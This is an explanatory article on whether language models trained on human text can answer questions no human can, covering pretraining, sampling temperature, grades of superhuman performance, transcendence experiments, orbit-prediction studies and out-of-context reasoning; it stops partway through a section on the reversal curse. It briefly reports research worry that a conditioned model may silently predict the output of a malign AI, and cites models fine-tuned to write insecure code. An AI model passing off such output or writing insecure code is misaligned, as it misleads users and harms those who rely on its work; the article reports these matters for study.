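# Can language models answer questions that no human can? Generalisation beyond the training data, with and without goals

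## What does it mean to answer a question that no human can?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It produces sentences, computer code and answers to questions by repeatedly choosing a word and adding it to the text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models learn first from text that people wrote, so one might ask whether they can ever answer a question that none of those people could. That depends partly on what counts as "superhuman", what sort of question is meant, and whether anyone could recognise the right answer.

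### How language models learn

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next token of a large body of text well. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their example, with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The error measure, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next:

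- if the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82
- if the next word is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53

The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this on more text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right continuation. *Large Language Models* (2025), an overview for physicists, puts the usual amount of text at 100 billion to 100 trillion tokens.

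Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and so may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) classifies this training by the signal it uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the signal is a set of example questions paired with the desired answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that the loss is the same as in pretraining and only the data change, to a much smaller and better collection.

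In reinforcement learning, the model's answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the scores come from people who choose between two answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from an automatic check, such as running a program against a set of tests. Supervised fine-tuning requires someone who can write the right answer, whereas reinforcement learning requires only someone or something that can recognise a better one, which is often much easier.

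Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one, so later steps can use partial results from earlier ones.

A model can give many answers to the same question, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable one. The network produces a raw score for each token, and the program divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of the word "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token.

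No training set contains every question, so a useful model has to generalise. Suppose a model has learned addition from sums of three-digit numbers. A three-digit sum that was missing from its training is a new example of a familiar kind. A sum of two thirty-digit numbers is an example of a new kind, or "out of distribution", and a model that can do the first may still fail at the second. The economist Tom Cunningham notes that systems trained to copy experts are fragile in situations absent from their training (Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*). When a model produces text token by token, early mistakes can also take it further and further from anything it was trained on. Questions that no human can answer may be of either kind. Some need only a familiar step applied to an unusual pair of facts, while others need an idea that nobody has recorded.

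### Four grades of superhuman answering

"Better than humans" can mean better than a typical person, a crowd, the best expert, or whichever expert is best on the particular question. Cunningham writes these as four inequalities. Let $a(q)$ be the correct answer to question $q$, $\bar a(q)$ the model's answer, and $\hat a_i(q)$ the answer of person $i$ out of $n$ people. $E$ is the average over questions. Squaring the errors makes an answer that is too high count the same as one that is too low by the same amount.

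| Grade | The model's error $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$ is no larger than | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | the average person's error |
| Medium | $E[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ | the error of the averaged answer |
| Strong | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | the error of the best person overall |
| Super-strong | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | the error of the best person on each question |

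(In Cunningham's own notation the last minimum stands inside the square, where it would pick out the most negative difference. His label, "error of best human by question", makes the intended meaning plain.)

Three people and three numerical questions are enough to pull the grades apart.

| Question | Correct answer | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average of the three | Smallest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
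| 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | 39 | 33 | 36 | 9 |
| Mean squared error | | 24 | 39 | 9 | 18 | 3 |

The average person's error is (24 + 39 + 9) / 3 = 24, so a model needs an error of at most 24 for the weak grade. The limits for the other grades are 18 for medium, 9 (Chloe's score) for strong and 3 for super-strong. A model that misses every answer by 4 has a mean squared error of 16 and reaches only weak and medium. A model that misses by 2 has an error of 4, which beats Chloe but is too high for super-strong. A model that misses by 1 reaches all four grades, although Ana is still better on question 1 and Ben on question 2. Even the super-strong grade is an average, and the third question is the only one here that none of the three people can answer.

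Weak is always the easiest grade, but either medium or strong can be the harder of the other two, as Cunningham remarks. A small change to the example shows why. If Ben erred by the same amounts in the opposite direction, answering 4 and 21 instead of 16 and 39, his own score would stay at 39, but his mistakes would cancel other people's, and the error of the averaged answer would drop from 18 to 3.3. If Chloe also answered 17 instead of 23 on question 2, that error would drop to 0.7, below even the super-strong threshold. The average on question 3 would then be exactly 30, an answer none of the three gave.

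That last result qualifies part of Cunningham's argument. He holds that imitation easily reaches the first three grades by cancelling noise and pooling specialists, but that super-strong performance needs one of his three other mechanisms. Cancelling noise can be enough for super-strong performance when the answers are numerical and their errors fall on both sides of the truth. It will not help with a proof, because proofs can't be averaged.

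Researchers also use "transcendence" to describe a trained model that scores higher than the best of the sources that produced its training data. This is the strong grade, with those sources in place of people. It is a real achievement, but a model can reach it without ever answering a question that none of the sources could answer.

The super-strong grade is hard to measure. In 2023 Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman answering, and one reason he gave was that many tests take human labels as the truth. If every labeller missed a dog in a photograph, the test marks a model wrong for detecting it. He suggests getting the truth from another source, either by photographing real dogs, so that the photographer knows the answer, or by blurring pictures whose content was clear beforehand.

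### Four kinds of unanswered question

Some answers are scattered, meaning that they follow from facts that different people already know but nobody has combined. Cunningham's model contains a small example with three unknown quantities, x, y and z. One person knows that x + y + z = 8 and x − y + z = 4, and can deduce that y = 2. Another knows that x + y + z = 8 and x + y − z = 6, and can deduce that z = 1. Neither can work out x − y − z alone, but someone who knows all three equations can subtract 2y and 2z from x + y + z to get 8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

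In a real case from medicine, Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels go into spasm in the cold. One link was blood viscosity, which a component of fish oil can lower and which doctors had reported to be abnormally high in Raynaud patients. The two groups of articles did not cite each other, and nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reported that a controlled trial with 32 patients had since given it some support. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, concede that there is no way to tell whether the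 idea had already occurred to someone, and claim only that it was not in the printed record.

A checkable open problem is a question nobody has answered, whose answer people could check if someone produced it. For example, every known method may fail to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone given the factors can check them by multiplying. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that come close to this description from about three million unanswered ones on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They required each question to be at least two years old and have no answers, and used language models to discard questions without objective, verifiable answers. However, a question can go unanswered on a website even if someone could answer it. Some of the 500 ask for the title of a book from a half-remembered plot, and someone who has read the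 book may remember it.

Other questions can be settled only by running an experiment or waiting for an event. Whether fish oil would help Raynaud patients was in this category until the trial ended, so a question can change category. Combining findings from the literature produced the hypothesis, which then had to be tested in patients. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, insists that every hypothesis found this way be tested. Cunningham imagines a model trained on records of the night sky that contain a regularity no astronomer has noticed. Its prediction of Venus's position on 16 June could be better than any expert's, and anyone could check it by looking at the sky that day.

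Finally, people have no agreed way to check the answers to some questions, such as how much the suffering of a fish should count against the suffering of a person. Cunningham raises a different case, in which human judgment is the standard. If a sentence means whatever ordinary readers take it to mean, a model can be more consistent than any one reader, but it cannot be right where all of them are wrong, except on a few odd sentences.

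The evidence needed depends on the kind of question. When the facts behind an answer are scattered across sources, experimenters can plant them separately in the training data and then ask for the conclusion. They can also do what Bekhuis suggests for older discovery software: cut the literature off at a past date and see whether the system recovers a later finding. For an open problem whose solution can be checked, one correct solution is enough, however it was produced. Predictions of events need to be date-stamped, and there must be many of them, since a single success could be luck. When an answer can't be checked, experimenters can only see whether people agree with it or find it persuasive, and neither makes it true. Success on checkable questions, such as finding prime factors, is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer uncheckable ones, such as how much moral weight fish have.

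### Holding an answer, giving it and recognising it

Discussions of whether language models can answer questions beyond human ability often fail to distinguish three claims: that the model has the answer, that it gives the answer when asked, and that people can tell the answer is right. A model can have the answer but not give it when asked, or give it when people can't tell that it is right.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap between the facts a model holds internally and those it gives in its outputs. They scored knowledge of a fact by the share of pairs in which the model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. With two correct phrasings and three wrong answers there are six pairs, so a model that orders five of them correctly scores 5/6. They calculated this score from the probabilities the model gives to its outputs or its own verdict on whether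 an answer is true, and compared it with an internal score from a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. They tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The internal score was higher in all three, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 samples at temperature 1.

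People already knew these facts, and the method depends on that. The classifier learned from about 2,000 questions with known answers, and when the model never produced the right answer, the researchers added it to the candidates by hand. Nobody can add the right answer to a question that no one has answered. The experiment shows that a model can contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, but it leaves open whether any of that knowledge is new to humanity.

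Elicitation means getting a model to use what it already has rather than teaching it something new, and the wording of the prompt may matter a great deal. Cunningham compares two prompts for his imaginary sky-watching model. Asked directly where Venus will be, the model should answer as an astronomer of the time would, mistakes included. But if it is given the start of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the position the records imply. The model could therefore give the better answer, but the direct question would not elicit it. This is a thought experiment, and Cunningham had no clear real example.

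Recognising a correct answer is a separate difficulty from producing one. Nie and colleagues had language models screen candidate answers to their 500 unsolved questions before any human reviewed them. On a different set of hard questions with known answers, the most selective screen rejected three quarters of the correct answers, and only 40% of the answers it approved were correct. Of the unsolved questions, 144 had an answer that passed the screening. Human reviewers were able to judge the answers to 91 of these and accepted 10. Many of the answers they rejected cited references that do not exist. Stronger models have since replaced the 2025 models used in the study, but human checking was also a bottleneck. For the other 53 questions, one program had given an answer and another had approved it, but no person had yet established whether it was true.

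## Does learning to predict human text limit a model to what humans know?

During pretraining, a model's loss is lower when it gives a high probability to whatever a person wrote next, and people often write things that are wrong. Suppose 95 out of 100 writers finish a sentence with the same mistake. The average loss is lowest if the model gives that mistake a probability of 0.95, and a model that put nearly all its probability on the truth would have a much higher loss. At a sampling temperature near zero, a well-trained model would repeat the mistake every time.

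The same reasoning seems to rule out answers to unsolved problems. When people write about an open problem, they usually explain why it is hard or attempt a solution that fails. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore do the same, and more training would only make a model better at imitating them.

This is a good argument about what a base model will write in reply to an ordinary question, but the model could still contain something new. It could use a fact that nobody has noticed to predict what somebody will write next.

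### Text contains more than its authors knew

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a well-known reply to the ceiling argument, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2023) points out that writing a text and predicting it are different tasks (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models). Someone who wants to write "8633 = 89 × 97" can pick the two primes and multiply them. A model that has read only "8633 =" has to find the factors, which is harder, and with large enough primes nobody knows how to do it. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to factor such numbers either. He used the example to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

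Predicting even ordinary text can be harder than writing it. Scientists run an experiment before they write down the result, and journalists report events that have already happened, but a model has to predict both from the preceding words. Human errors can also be hard to predict. A person makes a slip without trying, but to predict the exact slip, a model needs to represent both the task and how the person gets it wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

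*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a historical example. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night, but he never found the laws that govern their motion. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to show that the orbits are ellipses. A hypothetical model trained only on text from 1601 or earlier would have to predict each position of Mars that Brahe entered in his journal.

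Suppose the best theory of the time narrows the next entry down to 100 equally likely values, and an elliptical orbit narrows it down to 4. The loss on each entry is then −ln(1/100) ≈ 4.61 with the old theory and −ln(1/4) ≈ 1.39 with the ellipse. Training would strengthen any part of the network that helped to track the ellipse, for instance by correctly predicting the weeks when Mars appears to move backwards. Brahe's ignorance of the law makes no difference, because his numbers came from observation rather than theory. If one of his instruments had a consistent error, the model would learn that too, because it is trained to predict what Brahe writes, not where Mars is.

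The astronomers' explanations in the same training text would still follow the old theory, and the model would have to predict those as well.

### Getting the better answer out

Cunningham's two Venus prompts draw on this double content. The direct question calls for the astronomers' answer, while the half-finished observation record calls for the position that the records imply. If someone asks the model whether the sky contains an undiscovered pattern, Cunningham says, it should reply as a scientist of the time would, that no pattern is known. But researchers could also have it complete observation records for hundreds of dates, then plot the results and look for the pattern themselves.

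For this to work, the model must extrapolate from the records better than the astronomers did. Much simpler statistical methods provide a precedent. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which linear regression beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few cues.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea into a general method. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor of the world seen through a "camera", meaning the whole process that carries events onto web pages and web pages into the training data. A prompt gives the model evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what kind of world would produce that text, which the paper calls conditioning. If we learn that someone will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that the treasure is there today. Similarly, a user could give the model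 a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for a record from a year later. To predict the second record well, the model would have to work out what the researcher did in between. The user would then be asking for the results of a year's research, whereas a plain question would produce only what people already say.

However, the method can only condition on observations, and observations can mislead. Hubinger and colleagues borrow the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A thief who puts a screen in front of the lens can make the picture look normal after the diamond has gone. Likewise, a prompt that begins "The following paper solved the problem" establishes only that some text contains those words. The text could be fiction, or a paper with a mistake nobody has spotted yet. If the model can't produce the real solution, a persuasive wrong one may well be the most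 probable continuation.

Hubinger and colleagues also claim only modest gains. They expect conditioning to reach "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities", where superhuman means better than people at an individual task. They think simulating many such workers for a long time doesn't take a system beyond that level. Their main worry is that the model will predict the output of another AI, possibly a malign one, without the user realising. The further an answer lies beyond human ability, the less plausible a human author becomes, and the more likely the model is to write what it predicts an advanced AI would write. They are also unsure whether their picture still fits a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

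### Perfect prediction and achievable prediction

Both the Brahe example and conditioning assume a very good predictor. Several people who replied to Yudkowsky agreed that predicting text does not limit a model to human level, but doubted that we can infer much about real models from this. In a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic points out that people try to predict lottery numbers, and that we can't judge how clever they are from the difficulty of that task. The critic adds that human brains predict what the eyes will see next, which in the limit is as hard as predicting the internet, and argues that what matters in practice is how a system uses limited computing power. Using it to predict someone's random slips is mostly a waste, and following the same faulty steps may be the way to predict a systematic error with the least computation. Yudkowsky answered that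 he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text stops a model from becoming smarter than the people who wrote it, and the critic agreed with him about that.

Another reply involves a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which might be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a player can ignore the message and still win a third of the time without learning any cryptography, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show how capable a player is.

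The Brahe example has this weakness when the journal is only a tiny part of the training text. In the invented numbers above, finding the ellipse lowers the loss by about 3.2 on each entry. If one token in a million is an entry, the average loss falls by roughly 0.000003. A model with limited capacity could reduce its average loss more by learning a more mundane pattern that appears more often.

Prediction training can even fail to teach things that the people who wrote the text find easy. An example from one thread of comments is the hash, a short string of characters that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't feasibly turn back into it. Suppose that many web pages print a hash first and the original text after it. A person can produce a correct pair by choosing the text first and calculating its hash, but a model that writes from left to right must start with the hash. It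 can't predict which hash is coming, so its loss is lowest when it spreads its probability evenly over the possible characters. When it writes its own pair, it therefore produces random characters followed by an unrelated text.

It is also unclear where a model's useful reasoning comes from. We can ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to write out a person's step-by-step thinking about the outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's skill comes from reasoning steps copied from people, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as they do in people. That would make the model more like the imitator described in the ceiling argument, but copied steps can still lead to new conclusions. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI might learn general ways of reasoning from people and then apply them faster and with fewer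 errors.

### Predicting planets without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the Brahe example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 observed positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated the intervals as tokens. They then trained a transformer (the network design behind today's large language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next token, as in pretraining on text.

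The model predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

Kepler could predict orbits too, but Newton's law of gravitation explained them and applied to much else. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model with something like this law inside it should quickly learn to output forces. They fine-tuned their orbit-predicting model on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands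 of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. On five samples of those predictions, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The program recovered Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

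The test was arguably unfair, because the simulated planets did not pull on one another, so ellipses were enough to predict every position, and almost nothing about a planet's own mass can be inferred from its path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. They gave the model two force values from each test system, and they trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula was still wrong. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

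Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 intervals starts training with a random internal code, so the network initially has no information about which intervals are neighbours. They found that the published model had learned only a rough map of space. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from these codes had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a set of fuzzy clouds. It is hard for a network to calculate a force from distances it represents so imprecisely.

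Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and the new models then predicted better than versions that used tokens. The researchers also varied how many past positions a model received, because under Newton's laws the last two are enough to determine the next one if the time steps are short. They then tested how well a linear formula could predict the shape of the ellipse, or the force, from the network's internal activity.

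| Past positions visible to the model | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |

Given 100 positions, the model in effect fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. Given two, it calculated something very close to Newton's force. The ellipse gave the better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Lower loss therefore favoured the shallower theory here, which counts against the hope that it leads to deeper ones. An accurate force appeared only when researchers who already knew Newton's law restricted the input, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for. The method is also a more lenient test than fine-tuning the model on forces, because a network can contain a quantity without using it in a new task.

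A modest version of the Brahe example still holds. Predicting the position of Mars better than Brahe could requires Kepler's ellipse but not Newton's law, and both teams trained models that predicted orbits accurately from positions alone. But their models had nothing else to learn, and their data came from clean simulations. A language model would have to pick out the same regularity from a few journals among billions of pages. If Anyone Builds It cites research on orbits in conceding that current language models are "not quite there yet".

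Chat models have read about Newton's law of gravitation many times and need only recognise where it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet around its sun. They also gave the force at ten of the 450 points, but labelled it only as an "outcome". Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor, although newer models may do better.

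In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of the sun and a planet like Mars, disguised them as data from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and asked ChatGPT Pro for the simple, almost geometrical rule behind them. In a single run, the model worked for 67 minutes and considered an arrangement equivalent to planets circling the sun, but it never reached ellipses. Panchekha allows that he might have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere, but his overall impression is that the task was solvable and beyond this model. When he told the model the answer, it spent another 41 minutes checking and judged it well supported.

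## How can a model outperform every person it learned from?

The solar-system models learned from measurements. Most training text instead records what people believe, and those people know different things and make different mistakes. Cunningham describes five ways in which a model that imitates many people could beat all of them:

- Noise: people answer the same question differently, and a model that always gives the typical answer avoids their slips.
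- Specialisation: people tend to write about what they know, so a model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist.
- Interpolation: a model can combine what different people know and answer a question that falls between their fields.
- Priors: a model may begin with different assumptions about which patterns are likely, and so find regularities that people missed in the same data, as in the Venus example.
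- Tacit knowledge: people can recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one, and a model that has learned to predict their judgments could use them to write it.

Cunningham had a mathematical model but few real examples. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on noise, specialisation and interpolation, which it calls skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation.

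### Outvoting the mistakes

The formal definition of transcendence comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. They imagine $k$ experts who answer questions. Expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$, and a reward function scores each answer. Let $R(f)$ be the average score of $f$ over a set of test questions, and $\hat f$ the trained model. Transcendence then means

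$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't outperform every expert it learned from by imitating them perfectly if each expert is equally likely to answer every question. The prediction loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mixture of all the experts, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Sampling from that mixture is the same as picking an expert at random and repeating that expert's answer, so the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores. If three experts score 40, 50 and 60, the model scores 50 on average. More training text would not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

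A lower sampling temperature changes the result. Suppose that 100 people each answer correctly 20% of the time, and that their errors fall independently and evenly on 50 wrong answers. On a typical question, 20 people give the right answer and the other 80 split between the wrong ones, at 1.6 people each. The model therefore learns a probability of 0.2 for the right answer and 0.016 for each wrong one. At temperature 1 it is right 20% of the time, just like its sources. A temperature of 0.5 has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling the results, so the right answer gets 0.04 / (0.04 + 50 × 0.000256) ≈ 0.76. Near zero, the model gives whichever answer the most people gave, which is almost always the right one. In effect it holds a vote and reports the winner. (Developers can also train a model on the results of such votes, but here the vote happens only when the model answers.)

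The people's errors have to be independent. If 30 of the 100 people share the same misconception and only 20 know the right answer, lowering the temperature makes the model always give the misconception, and its score on that question falls from 20% to zero.

Abreu and colleagues tested something close to this example. They invented about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts that no pretrained model could have seen. They then simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts, had random false beliefs about the rest, and wrote paragraphs about both. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, on the writings of 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, it completed over 80% of the facts correctly near temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

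Zhang and colleagues used chess games to study real people's mistakes. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess, made three sets limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a transformer with 50 million weights on each. The training data contained the written moves and the result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

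At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and they blunder in different places.

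The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. If so, better players would make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes for the majority to outvote, and would be held back by weaknesses they share. Moves did vary less in the data sets that included stronger players, as they would if this explanation were right. However, the researchers could measure this variation only in common positions, mostly from the beginning and end of games, and three data sets are too few to establish the cause.

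The chess result also goes beyond the proof. After about 16 moves most positions are unique, so there are no moves from the same position in other games to count. The model must be pooling moves from positions it represents as similar.

On a single question, a vote can select only an answer that somebody has already given. Voting therefore can't find a missing idea, but it can make a long task possible. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps and each person gets each step right 90% of the time. A person would finish without an error about once in 38,000 attempts, since 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027, whereas a vote at every step would nearly always succeed. A model could solve a checkable open problem this way if people already knew how to do every step. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

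### Finding the right specialist

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but the few who know better may write more about the subject. The proof that imitation can't beat the best expert doesn't account for this possibility, because it assumes that all experts are equally likely to answer every question.

A cryptographer might get 90% of cryptography questions right but only 10% of law questions, and a lawyer might have the opposite scores. On an equal mix of these questions, each scores 50%. If both write equally about both subjects, a model that imitates them at temperature 1 also scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, still at temperature 1.

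Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two experts $a$ and $b$ can beat both in this way only if

$$E\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, the expert who knows more about a question must, on the whole, also write more about it. If the cryptographer and the lawyer each wrote 80% of the texts about the other's subject, the model would score only 26%. Cunningham suggests that the people who write most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may be the least accurate. In 2023, he found that GPT-4 answered a question about the character of Virgos with a factual-sounding list of their traits.

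In the fictional world, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy also rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew. But even at the loosest setting, an expert was five times as likely to state a fact from an area they had mastered as one from an area they knew nothing about. People on the internet may be less disciplined.

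Selection helps explain how one chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky better than any one person could. But selection alone can only produce answers that somebody already knew.

### Combining facts from different people

Selection isn't enough when the facts behind an answer are scattered, because no one person knows them all. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson called such answers "undiscovered public knowledge". One example was his idea that fish oil might help Raynaud patients. AI researchers call a question that requires two linked facts a two-hop question, and they call the thing that links the facts the bridge. In Swanson's example, the bridge was blood viscosity.

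To test whether a model could make such connections, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert a single area of the fictional world and had them write only true statements. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on six million paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 two-hop facts, each combining two facts from the same area, such as who governs the place where a certain character died. The test questions combined facts from different areas, so no expert could have answered them, and the model had to answer immediately, without first stating the intermediate answer, such as the place of death.

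The model answered 34% of the questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would score 20%. Naming something directly connected to the first item in the question could account for about 9%. Together, these shortcuts could explain at most 29%, so the model was probably combining some of the facts.

Abreu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. A learner could memorise every two-hop fact separately, or store the single facts once and learn a rule for joining them. If training favours the simpler solution, the learner should end up with the rule once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by enough to make up for storing the rule as well. In their experiment, 80,000 two-hop examples outnumbered the 54,500 single facts. More examples steadily raised the score, but a result of 34% suggests that counting stored facts is a poor guide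 to what a network learns.

Chain of thought raised the score to over 60%. When the model wrote the name of the bridge before its answer, it had to recall only one fact at a time, and each was a fact that some expert knew. Abreu and colleagues describe this as reducing generalisation to selection. Swanson worked in a similar way, since he had the articles in front of him and wrote down the steps.

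### Inferring a fact that no document states

A conclusion may also depend on hundreds of small pieces of evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about cities with names such as "City 50337". The statements gave only distances and directions to other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the unknown city on a circle, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually decides between them. The researchers added noise to the distances and gave the model 5,045 statements about each unknown city.

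They then asked for the name of City 50337 without showing the model any of the distances. The city was Paris, and across five such cities the models gave the right name 56% of the time without a chain of thought. The models also assigned a probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data rather than in the prompt. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the places when up to 200 of the documents were put in the prompt instead, again without a chain of thought, so the models had probably worked out the locations during training.

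In another of their experiments, each document recorded individual flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The fine-tuned models often failed to name the right bias, but models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases. Models trained on input-output pairs could also write down the underlying function when it was simple, such as x + 14, but did worse with more complicated functions.

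These answers were fully scattered, since no training document contained them, but the task was easier than making a discovery. Paris had appeared many times in the models' earlier training data, so they only had to identify it under a new name. Nearly every document in the experiment was also relevant, whereas ordinary training text mixes clues with unrelated material. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models.

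Work from 2025 found the same sort of inference in models' behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two examples by Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure. A model fine-tuned to answer with 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. Living in that century would explain the old names, but so would an interest in old bird books. Models can therefore draw conclusions from scattered evidence that doesn't establish them.

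### Facts that work in only one direction

Models can infer a city from distances, so some of their failures seem surprising. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B". In one example recounted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the training text says that Daphne Barrington directed a film. When the researchers then prompted the model with the description of the director, it assigned her name no higher probability than a random name.

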